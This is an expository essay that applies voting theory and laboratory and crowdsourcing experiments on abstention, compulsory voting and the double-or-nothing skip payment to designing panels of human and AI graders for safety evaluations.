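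The threshold is lower in small groups, because a mediocre voter is more likely to be among the best available. For a fixed panel of three graders with the same even spread of expertise, the same reasoning gives a threshold of about 0.66. Allowing abstention raises this panel's accuracy only from 0.844 to 0.848, whereas it added 15 percentage points on the panel with one grader at 0.9 and two at 0.55. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how unequal the graders are. If all have the same known accuracy, everyone votes in McMurray's model.

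McMurray proves that the best possible strategy for the group is for people to vote only if their expertise is above a certain threshold, and that this strategy is also an equilibrium. Discouraging people above the threshold from voting lowers accuracy. Forcing everyone to vote also lowers it, because the decision to vote then no longer provides information about a voter's expertise.

An evaluator can apply the result without asking graders to do any game theory. McMurray points out that voters can behave as if they were strategic by working out who should vote for the good of the group and acting accordingly. The evaluator can do the same calculation for the graders and state the threshold for giving a verdict in the instructions.

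Coverage is a poor measure of a panel's quality in this model. Better training for the graders who already vote raises the threshold for voting, so some other graders start to abstain and coverage falls while accuracy rises. Moderate training for graders just below the threshold leads them to vote, which raises both coverage and accuracy.

### Why compulsion can make insincere verdicts rational

If graders can't abstain, they may have good reason to misreport what they saw. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that sincere voting is generally not an equilibrium in Condorcet's setting, even when all voters have the same aim. Krishna and Morgan explain the problem in *Voluntary Voting* (2009) with an example that fits safety grading well.

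Three voters must choose between two candidates who are equally likely to be the better one. If the first candidate is better, every voter receives evidence for that candidate. If the second is better, each voter receives evidence for the second with a probability between one half and one, and otherwise receives evidence for the first. The equivalent for graders is that safe outputs always look safe, while harmful ones look harmful to some graders and safe to the rest, so one grader seeing harm is enough to prove that the output is harmful.

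If the other two graders report sincerely, the verdict of a grader who sees nothing wrong matters only when those two split, which happens only if one of them has found harm. The grader who sees nothing wrong should therefore vote "harmful". But if everyone reasoned this way, the panel would call every safe output harmful. In equilibrium, graders who see nothing wrong choose their verdict partly at random.

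Suppose half the outputs are harmful and each grader spots a harmful one with probability 0.6. Graders who find harm always report it. The table shows the panel's accuracy when graders who find none use the best strategy available to them, and in two cases where everyone reports sincerely.

| Rule | Graders who see nothing wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory majority, sincere verdicts | Always say "safe" | 0.824 |
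| Compulsory majority, strategic verdicts | Say "safe" 90% of the time, otherwise "harmful" | 0.838 |
| Voluntary majority | Say "safe" 55% of the time, otherwise abstain | 0.867 |
| Single flag, sincere verdicts | Always say "safe" | 0.968 |

When graders must vote, insincere verdicts improve the panel's accuracy but make individual verdicts misleading. An evaluator who later reads the record will find "harmful" verdicts from graders who saw no harm. Voluntary participation does better and avoids this problem.

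Switching from majority rule to the single-flag rule improves accuracy far more than letting graders abstain. When graders never flag safe outputs, one flag proves harm, but under majority rule the other graders can outvote it. The advantage shrinks if graders raise false alarms. If each grader wrongly flags 10 percent of safe outputs, accuracy under the single-flag rule falls from 0.968 to about 0.83.

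### Voluntary and compulsory voting compared

Krishna and Morgan generalize the example. Their voters all have the same aim, and the two candidates are equally likely to be better. Each voter receives one piece of evidence, which points to the better candidate with probability r if that is the first candidate and s if it is the second, where 1/2 < s < r < 1. Given which candidate is better, the evidence is independent across voters. All voters are equally competent, and their number follows a Poisson distribution. Majority rule applies, and a coin toss breaks ties.

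The reason to abstain in this model is unequal evidence, whereas in McMurray's it is unequal expertise. Mistakes are more common in the second state, so evidence for the first candidate is less conclusive than evidence for the second. When voting is voluntary and free and the electorate is large enough, everyone with the stronger evidence votes and some of those with the weaker evidence abstain.

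Everyone who votes does so sincerely. Suppose a voter has evidence for the first candidate and finds it worthwhile to vote for that candidate. A vote for the second candidate can change the result if there is a tie or if the first candidate leads by one, and a lead for the first candidate is some evidence that the first candidate is better. The situations in which a vote for the second candidate would matter therefore favor the first candidate even more, so switching would do harm. Voters who don't trust their evidence enough to follow it can abstain instead of voting against it.

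Under compulsory voting, sincere voting is not an equilibrium in large electorates if r and s differ, but it remains one if they are equal. An evaluator can check for this problem by measuring how often graders miss harm and how often they raise false alarms. If the two rates are similar, compulsion gives graders little reason to misreport.

When voting takes no time or effort, the option to abstain can't lower the accuracy of the best equilibrium, because voters with a common aim can all choose to vote. The option strictly raises accuracy once the expected number of voters is above a minimum, which is 11 when r is 0.75 and s is about 0.67. When r is 0.9 and s is 0.6, the proof requires 13 voters, but Krishna and Morgan calculate an improvement for every expected size from two up. For committees of about 5 to 15 members, the improvement is around 3 percent.

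Even a small inconvenience may also keep people from voting, because one vote among thousands rarely changes the result. Krishna and Morgan assume that the inconvenience of voting is private to each voter, unrelated to the evidence, and arbitrarily close to zero for some voters. As the electorate grows, the share who vote falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the expected number of voters grows without limit, and the probability that the better candidate wins approaches one. Compulsory voting is equally accurate in the limit but inconveniences everyone, so voluntary voting is better overall. The published version, *Voluntary voting* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012), reaches the same conclusions.

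The result fails if voting takes real effort even for those who find it easiest. Turnout then stays limited however large the electorate becomes, and accuracy need not approach certainty. Krishna and Morgan propose making voting easier instead of compulsory. For an evaluator, this might mean giving graders shorter transcripts or a better interface.

### Effort costs on a small panel

We can infer little about a panel of three from a result about very large electorates. *Costly Voting and Inefficient Participation* (Ghosal and Lockwood, 2004) gives a small example in which compulsory voting does better than voluntary voting. Its analysis builds on work by Tilman Börgers, who studied voters with opposed preferences and no right answer to find. In that setting, each vote makes other people's votes less likely to affect the result. Voters ignore this harm, so too many vote, and compulsion makes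 the problem worse.

When voters share an aim and vote on their evidence, an opposing effect discourages participation. A well-founded vote helps everyone, but the person who casts it bears the whole burden of voting and counts only a share of the benefit. Ghosal and Lockwood prove that this effect is the stronger of the two, so participation is too low. If every voter became slightly more willing to take part, everyone would gain on average.

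In their example, three voters are each right with probability 0.75. Each learns their cost of participating, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.0938 on a scale where a right decision is worth 1. They decide whether to participate before they see any evidence, much as graders might accept a batch of work before reading it. When participation is voluntary, each voter takes part with probability 0.73 and the panel is right 78 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent when participation is compulsory. After subtracting the average cost per voter, compulsory participation still has the higher value, 0.797 compared with 0.756.

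Uncertainty about whether the others will vote explains much of the low turnout. If both of the others vote, a third vote raises accuracy by about 0.094, almost exactly the highest possible cost of voting. If only one of them votes, a second vote adds nothing, because two graders who break ties with a coin toss are no more accurate than one. Graders who doubt that both of the others will vote therefore have less reason to vote themselves, and when they abstain, the others have less reason to vote too.

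The example assumes that everyone who takes part reads the evidence and uses it. Evaluators can compel a grader to submit a verdict more easily than they can compel careful reading. A tired human grader who must answer may click at random, and then the calculation no longer applies. This kind of effort is not a burden for AI judges, since the evaluator pays for each call and can decide directly whether another verdict is worth its price.

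### Graders with different preferences

On some grading questions, graders would disagree even if they all had the same information. When a panel compares two replies for tone or wit, for example, its members may have different tastes. The evaluator then wants to know what most people prefer, and abstention can distort the result even though no one is mistaken.

Krasa and Polborn (2009), in *Is mandatory voting better than voluntary voting?*, study elections in which each citizen supports one of two candidates, knows each candidate's expected share of support, and has a private cost of voting drawn from the same distribution. Supporters of the more popular candidate are more tempted to leave the voting to others, so they turn out at a lower rate. That candidate therefore has a larger share of support among the people who stay at home than in the whole population. If one more of the candidate's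 supporters votes and changes the result, most of those at home benefit.

A subsidy for voting, or a fine for abstaining, therefore usually raises total welfare in a large electorate. The exceptions are an evenly divided population (the case Börgers analyzed) and a small electorate in which nearly everyone already votes. In an example with 20 citizens, everyone votes when support is close to even. When one candidate's expected share is around 60 percent, a few people who find voting burdensome abstain, and a subsidy slightly lowers welfare. At higher shares, a subsidy raises welfare because voluntary voting then carries a serious risk of electing the less popular candidate.

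Differences in voting costs between the two candidates' supporters can do more damage than free riding. In *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025), the cost of voting depends on which candidate a person supports. People vote only if they estimate their influence to be at least as large as their cost, and everyone who votes does so sincerely. The "better" candidate is the one with more supporters.

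If people estimate their influence realistically, they expect it to shrink toward zero as the electorate grows. Only those who find voting essentially no burden keep voting, and the candidate with more supporters among them wins, even if most of the population prefers the other candidate. The same could happen on a grading panel if "harmful" verdicts required a written explanation and "safe" verdicts took one click. Graders who thought an output harmful would then have more reason to abstain than those who thought it safe, and hiring more graders would not correct the bias.

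Because many people overestimate their influence in a close race, Meir and Ghalme also study voters who expect their vote to matter when they foresee a tie, however many others vote. Turnout can then settle near a point where the two sides have almost equal numbers of voters. How reliably the leading candidate wins depends on how quickly the lead in vote share shrinks as the population, N, grows. Random variation in the vote shares shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If the lead shrinks more slowly than that, the leader's chance of winning approaches certainty, as in Condorcet's theorem, and if it shrinks faster, the chance approaches 50%.

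In one version, people estimate their influence as m^(−a) · n^(−b), up to a fixed maximum, where m is the expected margin, n is the expected number of voters, and a and b are positive constants. The lead then shrinks in proportion to N^(−b/a), so Condorcet's result still holds if a is larger than 2b, meaning that voters respond strongly enough to the margin relative to the size of the electorate. The paper's text and summary table reverse this inequality, but its lemma on the rate of convergence implies the direction given here. If a equals 2b, the leader's chance of winning levels off below certainty as the electorate grows, at about 95 percent in the paper's numerical example.

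These results concern preferences and costs, and they don't refute the case for abstention among graders who share an aim. Meir and Ghalme treat the swing voter's curse as a separate problem, because it stems from voters' beliefs about their competence.

### Which assumptions a panel of graders meets

Graders plausibly share an aim when they apply the same written standard to a factual question. The three AI models that labeled faulty engineering code from a single codebook come close to this case. A shared aim is less plausible when graders disagree about what counts as harm, and a grader that wants a particular result does not share it. Partial agreement may be enough to justify some abstention, because McMurray shows that a weaker form of the argument holds as long as voters' interests are positively correlated.

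Graders also need to know how accurate they are. The models of McMurray and of Feddersen and Pesendorfer assume this knowledge, but Karge's work on learning one's own competence shows that gaining it can take a lot of feedback. McMurray considers voters who overestimate their own accuracy but recognize overconfidence in others. These voters still vote only if they think their accuracy is above a threshold, but more of them vote. A panel of overconfident graders would therefore behave more like one in which voting is compulsory.

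Strategic voters also need some idea of how many others are voting and how accurate they are. An AI judge that receives one output and one set of instructions, with no mention of a panel, cannot reason this way. It is likely to report what it finds, so forcing it to vote need not make its verdicts insincere. But nothing would lead it to abstain in favor of better judges unless the evaluator's instructions called for it. Laboratory experiments can test whether people reason about pivotal votes when they do have this information.

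All the models in which there is a right answer assume that voters' evidence is independent given that answer. AI panels violate this assumption most clearly, as Kohli's nine judges did. When judges share errors, a threshold based on accuracy alone will admit too many similar judges and may exclude a weaker one that makes different mistakes.

The case for letting graders abstain depends on deciding the outcome by a majority of the verdicts cast, so that an abstention favors neither side. Krishna and Morgan note that some committees, such as those that decide on university tenure, require a majority of everyone present. An abstention then works like a "no" vote, so they class voting on these committees as compulsory in effect. Abstentions have a similar effect in evaluation software that requires a majority of the whole panel.

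Suppose that the panel with one expert needs two of its three graders to agree before a result counts. If B and C both abstain, the panel returns no result on any output, even though A's verdict is always right. If only B abstains and C always votes "safe", the panel correctly clears every safe output but returns no result on any harmful one. In either case, an evaluator who counts only confirmed harms would report no harmful outputs, although A had identified all of them.

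## Laboratory experiments on voting with and without abstention

Voters in these models have to work out when their vote would matter and what that implies about everyone else's evidence. Economists have tested whether people behave this way by paying students to vote on questions with a known right answer. Typically, a computer secretly picks one of two jars, each subject sees one ball from it, and everyone in the group earns money if the majority names the right jar. The experimenters set how accurate the evidence is and know which ball each subject saw, so they can tell when someone votes against their own evidence.

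### Leaving the decision to informed voters

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, ran the first laboratory test of the swing voter's curse, with 56 Princeton students in groups of seven. Each jar held six white balls and two colored ones, red in jar 1 and yellow in jar 2. Only the colored balls distinguished the jars, so each subject had a one in four chance of learning which jar was in use. Subjects could vote for either jar or abstain. Each earned 80 cents if the group was right and 5 cents if it was wrong, with ties broken at random. To imitate partisans, the computer added zero, two or four votes for jar 1, and subjects knew how many.

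Informed subjects voted for the right jar all 422 times. The table shows what uninformed subjects did.

| Chance of jar 1 | Computer votes for jar 1 | Abstained: predicted | Abstained: observed | Voted for jar 2: predicted | Voted for jar 2: observed | Voted for jar 1: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 100% | 91% | 0% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 64% | 51% | 36% | 43% | 6% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 24% | 19% | 76% | 77% | 4% |
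| 5/9 | 0 | 100% | 73% | 0% | 7% | 20% |
| 5/9 | 2 | 67% | 63% | 33% | 30% | 6% |
| 5/9 | 4 | 27% | 38% | 73% | 58% | 4% |

The last row is the hardest test of the theory. Most of the votes uninformed subjects cast were for jar 2, even though jar 1 was more likely. These votes offset the computer's votes and left the decision to informed subjects.

This helped the groups. Suppose jar 2 is correct, the computer casts four votes for jar 1, and three members are informed. If the other four members abstain, jar 1 wins four to three. Using the voting rates they observed, Battaglini and colleagues estimate that groups with at least three informed members chose the correct jar nearly every time, even against four computer votes.

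Subjects did worst when the odds favored jar 1 and the computer cast no votes. Uninformed subjects voted for jar 1 in a fifth of their decisions (30 percent in one session and 10 percent in the other). These votes lowered the accuracy of groups with only one informed member. Such groups would always have been right if the other members had abstained, but they were right only 75 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent at even odds. The published article of the same name, by Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010), also reports support for the theory.

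### Deferring to experts too often

Experts are rarely infallible, so the case for deferring to them depends on how much better they are than non-experts. Morton and Tyran (2008), in *Let the Experts Decide?*, studied this in Copenhagen with 141 subjects, in groups of three that stayed together for 60 rounds. Each member gained 30 points for a right decision and lost 70 for a wrong one, with six points worth one Danish krone. All members knew how accurate each person's evidence was, and each could vote or abstain.

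| Accuracy of the three members | Group accuracy if all vote | Group accuracy if one of the best votes alone | Abstention by the least accurate | Observed group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.87 |
| 0.83, 0.79, 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 42% | 0.84 |
| 0.83, 0.83, 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 32% | 0.86 |
| 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 7% | 0.69 |
| 0.79, 0.79, 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 6% | 0.83 |

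In the first group, the weaker members were right to abstain, and nearly all did. The second group has two equilibria, one in which all three members vote and one in which only the expert votes. If both weaker members vote, neither gains by abstaining. If one abstains, the other should too, because a second vote can change the outcome only by creating a tie with the expert. All three members voted in 41 percent of decisions, and the expert voted alone in 30 percent. In most of the rest, the expert and one weaker member voted, which gives an expected accuracy of 0.81, lower than in either equilibrium.

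In the third group, the weaker member has no good reason to abstain while both experts vote. A third vote changes nothing if the experts agree, and if they disagree, it replaces a coin toss with a verdict that is right 79 percent of the time. Yet in about 30 percent of decisions, both experts voted according to their evidence and the weaker member abstained. Each of these abstentions lowered the group's expected accuracy from 0.91 to 0.83.

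Subjects with an accuracy of 0.79 abstained 6 percent of the time when their colleagues were equally accurate, but 42 percent of the time when one colleague had an accuracy of 0.83. Morton and Tyran describe this deference to a slightly better informed colleague as a norm of letting the experts decide, which people follow whether or not it helps.

Group accuracy in the second and third groups was five to six points lower than it would have been if everyone had voted according to their evidence. Abstention doesn't explain the whole gap, because some subjects also voted against their evidence. Observed accuracy also didn't differ significantly among the first three groups, so the evidence that subjects deferred too much comes mainly from who abstained.

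The norm could also explain much of the abstention in the Princeton experiment, though it wouldn't lead anyone to vote for the less likely jar to cancel out the computer's votes. An evaluator should be careful about telling graders that some of their colleagues are experts, because unless the experts are much better at grading, the others may withhold verdicts that the panel needs.

### Compulsory and voluntary voting compared directly

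Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2014), in *Compulsory versus Voluntary Voting*, tested whether allowing abstention makes groups more accurate. They divided 216 University of Pittsburgh students into groups of nine and reshuffled the groups in each of 20 rounds. Each group voted on whether its members' balls came from the red jar, which held 90 percent red balls, or the blue jar, which held 60 percent blue balls. The jars were equally likely, and each member drew one ball. Every member earned 100 points, worth a dollar, if the group decided correctly, 50 if it tied and nothing if it was wrong.

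Each subject voted under only one of three rules, and each rule had four sessions. Under the compulsory rule, everyone had to choose red or blue. Under the free voluntary rule, subjects could also click "no choice". Under the third rule, each subject who abstained received a random bonus of 0 to 10 points, so voting meant giving up that bonus.

A blue ball is stronger evidence than a red one. A subject who draws blue can be 86 percent sure that the jar is blue, while a subject who draws red can be only 69 percent sure that it is red. If everyone votes sincerely and the other eight members split four to four, then four of them drew blue balls, which would be very unusual from the red jar. Even a subject holding a red ball should then be about 96 percent sure that the jar is blue.

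Under the compulsory rule, subjects with red balls should therefore sometimes vote blue. In the best equilibrium under the free voluntary rule, they abstain nearly half the time but never vote against their evidence. The table shows the predicted rate first and the observed rate second.

| | Compulsory | Voluntary, free | Voluntary, with a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects with a red ball who voted | 100% / 100% | 54% / 71% | 27% / 41% |
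| Subjects with a blue ball who voted | 100% / 100% | 100% / 94% | 55% / 70% |
| Insincere votes among voters with a red ball | 15.6% / 10.4% | 0% / 4.9% | 0% / 4.4% |
| Insincere votes among voters with a blue ball | 0% / 1.7% | 0% / 3.0% | 0% / 3.8% |
| Group accuracy | 90.3% / 85.6% | 93.1% / 89.7% | 85.4% / 84.4% |

Subjects adapted to each rule in the predicted direction. When they had to vote, those with weaker evidence sometimes voted against that evidence. When they could abstain, they often did, and those who voted nearly always voted sincerely, following their evidence. The difference in sincerity between the compulsory and free voluntary rules is only weakly significant over all 20 rounds, but clearer in the last ten.

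Groups were right in 137 of 160 decisions under the compulsory rule and 143.5 of 160 under the free voluntary rule, counting a tie as half. Bhattacharya and colleagues find no significant difference in accuracy over all rounds and call the observed difference negligible. But four sessions per rule are too few to exclude a real difference. The gap of four percentage points is also larger than the theory predicts, and it is weakly significant in the last ten rounds.

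The voting rates give better evidence that the rules were about equally accurate. If subjects vote at the observed rates and draw balls in the expected proportions, groups should be right about 88.9 percent of the time under the compulsory rule and 89.7 percent under the free voluntary rule. The compulsory groups seem to have been unlucky, drawing 973 red balls out of 1,440 when the expected number was 936. Extra red balls mislead a group that has the blue jar.

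### Why the option to abstain added so little

Even in theory, allowing abstention could raise expected accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points here, because insincere votes already provide much of the same benefit. The table shows the expected accuracy of a group of nine with these jars under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everyone votes sincerely, majority decides | 86.6% |
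| Everyone must vote, some with red balls vote blue | 90.3% |
| Some with red balls abstain, the rest vote sincerely | 93.1% |
| Everyone votes sincerely, three blue votes are enough for blue | 96.1% |

When everyone votes sincerely, red wins too often, because even the blue jar produces 40 percent red balls. Insincere votes and abstention both reduce the number of red votes. Insincere votes alone achieve more than half the improvement that abstention would. Abstention works better because a subject with a red ball who votes blue is wrong 69 percent of the time.

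Subjects also abstained less often than they should have. Those with red balls abstained 29 percent of the time instead of the predicted 46 percent, which eliminated most of the remaining advantage. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that subjects may have felt uncomfortable choosing "no choice". Abstention became much more common when it came with a bonus, though the bonus never exceeded a tenth of the prize for a right decision.

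The last row of the table shows a better solution than either participation rule. If the group names the blue jar whenever at least three of its nine members draw blue, it uses the information from the nine draws as well as possible, and no member can then help the group by misreporting. Changing the threshold helps more than letting people abstain, as it does with the single-flag rule for graders who never raise false alarms.

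### Paying for evidence

Subjects in these experiments received their evidence for free, but graders have to read an output before they can judge it. Großer and Seebauer (2013), in *The curse of uninformed voting*, represented this effort by charging subjects for evidence. They put 220 students in Cologne into groups of three or seven and formed new groups every round. Each student played 30 rounds under each participation rule. A student could pay 25 points for a signal that was right 75 percent of the time. Each group member received 200 points if the group's decision was right and nothing if it was wrong. Points were converted to money at 800 to the euro.

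In theory, students without a signal should always abstain if they can, and otherwise vote at random. Compulsory voting could encourage students to buy a signal, because voting without one may harm the result. But it could also discourage them, because one informed vote is less likely to improve the result if many others vote at random. In an equilibrium without mistakes, nobody in a group of seven with compulsory voting buys a signal.

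| Group size and rule | Share who bought a signal | Signals bought per group | Uninformed votes, as a share of all decisions | Right group decisions | Right decisions without the uninformed votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, voluntary | 35% | 1.05 | 25% | 62.0% | 65.4% |
| Three, compulsory | 47% | 1.40 | 53% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| Seven, voluntary | 27% | 1.90 | 29% | 66.0% | 74.4% |
| Seven, compulsory | 38% | 2.67 | 62% | 69.0% | 78.4% |

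Participants bought 34 percent more signals under compulsory voting in groups of three, and 41 percent more in groups of seven. Those who bought a signal almost always voted as it indicated, whether or not voting was compulsory. In groups of three, the extra information more than made up for the random votes, and compulsory voting was significantly more accurate. In groups of seven, the difference in accuracy wasn't significant.

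Uninformed students voted surprisingly often when they could have abstained, in 39 percent of such decisions in groups of three and 40 percent in groups of seven. More than half of all participants did so at least once, and the students didn't clearly learn to stop. Großer and Seebauer suggest that some didn't realize a random vote could do harm. Others may have known this but wanted to hide that they hadn't bought a signal, since the group saw how many votes each option received.

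To estimate how much the uninformed votes reduced accuracy, Großer and Seebauer removed them and recalculated the results (last column). In groups of seven, voluntary voting would then have been right 74.4 percent of the time, above the 69.0 percent that compulsory groups actually achieved. In groups of three, voluntary voting would still have been less accurate than compulsory voting, because these groups bought too little information.

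Average accuracy was below 75 percent under both rules and at both group sizes. One student who bought a signal and decided alone would have been more accurate, and the group would have paid for only one signal. If every member had bought a signal, accuracy would have been 84.4 percent in groups of three and 92.9 percent in groups of seven.

These results weaken the argument that requiring graders to give verdicts produces only careless ones. Being required to vote led some people to inform themselves, but many others guessed. An evaluator who requires verdicts should therefore check that graders have read the output, since the verdict alone doesn't show whether they did.

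### An explicit nil vote

A nil vote is an option on the ballot that supports neither side. With a similar option, such as a "cannot assess" button, an evaluator can require every grader to respond without requiring a verdict. Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro studied nil votes under both compulsory and voluntary voting, so their design can separate the effect of a nil vote from the effect of being free not to vote.

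The other experiments combine the two. In Pittsburgh, subjects under the voluntary rules had to click "red", "blue" or "no choice", and in Cologne the third button was "no color". Since all of them were present and had to respond, their voluntary voting was in effect compulsory voting with the option of a nil vote. The results therefore apply to a grader who opens the task and clicks "cannot assess", but not to one who never opens it.

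Adding a nil vote made little difference to accuracy when evidence was free. When evidence cost money, the nil vote removed many random votes but also led students to buy fewer signals, and accuracy in groups of three fell from 68.8 to 62.0 percent. The figures without uninformed votes suggest that if a nil vote didn't affect buying and every uninformed student used it, groups with compulsory voting would gain about 4 percentage points with three members and 9 with seven. But about two in five uninformed students voted for a color even when they could cast a nil vote.

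An evaluator could try to make graders more willing to cast a nil vote by telling them when to use it and keeping their choice private. These measures might help because the Pittsburgh subjects may have disliked "no choice" and the Cologne students may have wanted to hide their ignorance. Neither experiment tested them.

### From student voters to graders

These experiments are good evidence of how people respond to a voting rule when they know the incentives and the quality of their evidence. They also gave subjects a lot of practice. In Copenhagen, poorly informed subjects abstained more over successive rounds when one colleague was much better informed, and in Pittsburgh turnout moved closer to the predictions in the second half of each session. Graders who never learn which verdicts were right can't improve this way.

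Graders also rarely know their own accuracy, let alone their colleagues'. The Copenhagen subjects knew that they were right 79 percent of the time and their expert colleague 83 percent, and many still made the wrong choice. Graders who had to guess these figures might defer to someone less accurate than themselves.

The experiments also gave each subject separate evidence, so one person's misleading ball or signal did not make anyone else's more likely to mislead. Deferring to the expert lowered accuracy in the laboratory, but it can raise accuracy when voters share errors. Suppose the two weaker members of the second Copenhagen group always make the same mistakes. If everyone votes, the pair wins every disagreement with the expert and the group's accuracy is 0.79. If both abstain, the expert decides and accuracy is 0.83.

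AI judges may behave differently from students, who kept the money they won and knew that others were voting. Only experiments with AI judges can show how they respond to a "cannot assess" option.

Finally, the human subjects all gained from a right answer. The only partisan votes were cast by computer in the Princeton experiment, and subjects knew how many there were and which jar they favored. A grader who wants a particular result is unlikely to announce it. The experimenters could also see each subject's evidence, so they could tell whether someone who abstained knew the answer or had no idea. In a real evaluation, it may be impossible to tell whether a grader who abstained saw harm or saw nothing.

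## Studies of human raters who may skip

The students in these experiments earned money when their group was right. Researchers recruit many graders, however, on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people complete small online tasks for a few cents each. These workers typically earn more by completing more tasks, which gives them a reason to guess when they should skip.

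### Why a skip button is not enough

Suppose a worker can label an output "harmful" or "safe" or skip it, and has no idea which label is right. Skipping earns nothing. If every answer earns 5 cents, a guess earns 5 cents. If only right answers earn 5 cents, a guess still earns 2.5 cents on average. Either way, the worker earns most by answering everything. If a skip earned as much as an answer, the worker would earn money fastest by skipping everything without reading it.

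Fines could solve the problem. If a right answer earns a cents and a wrong one costs b cents, answering pays on average only when the probability of being right is above b/(a + b). But crowdsourcing platforms don't let customers fine workers, so *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposes a bonus that never falls below zero but still rewards workers for skipping questions they are unsure about.

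### The "double or nothing" payment

The evaluator mixes a few check questions, whose answers the evaluator already knows, with the real ones. Workers don't know which are which. The evaluator also chooses a confidence threshold T, and wants workers to answer when their probability of being right is above T and to skip when it is below. The bonus depends only on the check questions:

bonus = κ · (1/T)^C if no check question has a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise,

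where C is the number of right answers and κ is the starting amount. Each right answer multiplies the bonus by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer wipes it out. Workers may also receive a fixed payment that doesn't depend on their answers.

With three check questions, a threshold of 0.5 and a starting amount of 10 cents, the bonus doubles with each right answer.

| Answers to the three check questions | Calculation | Bonus |
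|---|---|---|
| Three right | 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 80 cents |
| Two right, one skipped | 10 × 2 × 2 × 1 | 40 cents |
| One right, two skipped | 10 × 2 × 1 × 1 | 20 cents |
| Three skipped | 10 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 10 cents |
| At least one wrong | Includes a factor of 0 | 0 cents |

Answering a question multiplies a worker's expected bonus by p/T, where p is the probability that the worker is right, and skipping leaves it unchanged. Answering therefore raises the expected bonus exactly when p is above T. Suppose a worker is 90 percent sure of two answers and 40 percent sure of the third. The expected bonus is 32.4 cents if the worker skips the third question and 25.9 cents if the worker answers it. If the worker were 60 percent sure of the third, answering would raise the expected bonus to 38.9 cents. Because any question might be a check question, the same reasoning applies to all of them.

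For a choice between "harmful" and "safe", the threshold must be above 0.5. A worker's preferred answer always has at least an even chance of being right, so a lower threshold would never give anyone a reason to skip.

### Why one mistake costs the whole bonus

Shah and Zhou derive this severe rule from a seemingly mild condition they call "no free lunch". If a worker attempts at least one check question and gets every attempted one wrong, the bonus must be zero. They prove that only the multiplicative payment meets this condition and also gives workers an incentive to answer only when their confidence is above the threshold.

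The core of the proof is short. A worker whose confidence is exactly T must earn the same on average by answering as by skipping, whatever happened on the other check questions:

T · (bonus if right) + (1 − T) · (bonus if wrong) = bonus if skipped.

Suppose a worker gets one check question wrong and skips the rest. The no-free-lunch condition sets that bonus to zero, so the right-hand side is zero for each of the other questions. Neither bonus on the left can be negative, so both must also be zero. A worker with one wrong answer and one right answer therefore gets no bonus, and repeating the argument extends this to any number of right answers. If the worker makes no mistakes, the same equation makes the bonus for a right answer 1/T times the bonus for a skip.

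An evaluator who drops the condition can produce the same threshold more gently by paying a separate fee for each skip and a fee 1/T times as large for each right answer. The drawback is that people who guess earn more. The table uses the amounts from one of Shah and Zhou's tasks, in which workers said whether photographs showed the Golden Gate Bridge. The task had three check questions, a threshold of two thirds and a starting amount of 5.9 cents. The separate fees are hypothetical and set to give a perfect worker the same total.

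| Worker's behavior | 5 cents per right answer, no skipping | Separate fees for right answers and skips | Double or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets all check questions right | 15.0 cents | 19.9 cents | 19.9 cents |
| Guesses every answer | 7.5 cents | 10.0 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Skips everything | Not possible | 13.3 cents | 5.9 cents |

Shah and Zhou prove that no other payment rule with the right incentives pays less to workers who answer at random. Their rule still pays workers who skip everything, which they show is unavoidable. If skipping everything earned nothing extra, a worker who was unsure of every answer would do better to guess on at least one. Evaluators therefore have to pay workers who skip because they are unsure, and some of that money may go to people who never looked at the questions. On the bridge task, a careful worker who is 95 percent sure of every answer expects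 about 17 cents, which is about 11 cents more than a worker gets for skipping all 21 photographs.

Workers can also lose the bonus through bad luck. One task had eight check questions, and a worker with a 95 percent chance of getting each one right would lose the whole bonus about a third of the time. Shah and Zhou reply that workers do tens to hundreds of small tasks a day, so their luck evens out. Workers who dislike risk will still skip too often. If a worker values money in proportion to its square root, a threshold of 0.5 acts like one of 0.71. An evaluator who knows how workers value money can adjust the payment to correct this.

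The method also needs questions with a definite right answer. If graders disagree with the evaluator about what counts as harm, the check questions will penalize them, and they may learn to skip contested outputs or copy the evaluator's view.

### Results on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou tested the payment in 2013 on nine tasks. Besides recognizing the bridge, workers identified dog breeds, flags, textures and heads of state, and transcribed license plates, two blurry texts and audio clips. Each task had three versions, with 35 workers in each. The first paid for each right answer and had no skip button. The second had a skip button and the double-or-nothing bonus. The third also asked workers how confident they were.

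Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and the total cost was usually the same or lower. Undated slides from the same project, also titled *Double or Nothing*, give figures for three tasks.

| Task | Answers of "I don't know" | Relative reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the bridge in 21 photographs | 20% | 75% |
| Naming the breed of dog in 85 photographs | 25% | 60% |
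| Transcribing 12 lines of text | 25% | 50% |

The slides don't define the error rate behind these reductions, which could be a share of all questions or only of attempted ones, and the size of the reduction depends on the definition. Suppose workers who must answer 100 questions get 14 wrong, and 10 of those mistakes are on 20 questions they would have skipped if allowed. Skipping leaves 4 mistakes in 80 answers. The error rate falls from 14 to 4 percent of all questions, a 71 percent reduction, but from 14 to 5 percent of attempted questions, a 64 percent reduction.

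Skipping leaves fewer answers to merge, so a panel may not do better even if its workers make fewer errors per answer. Shah and Zhou checked this on the five multiple-choice tasks by repeatedly drawing panels of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 workers and taking a majority vote. Workers who skipped still counted towards the size of the panel. When answers tied, the panel got partial credit if the right one was among them. In most cases, panels of workers who could skip made fewer errors than panels of the same size whose workers had to answer, and in many cases they made at most half as many.

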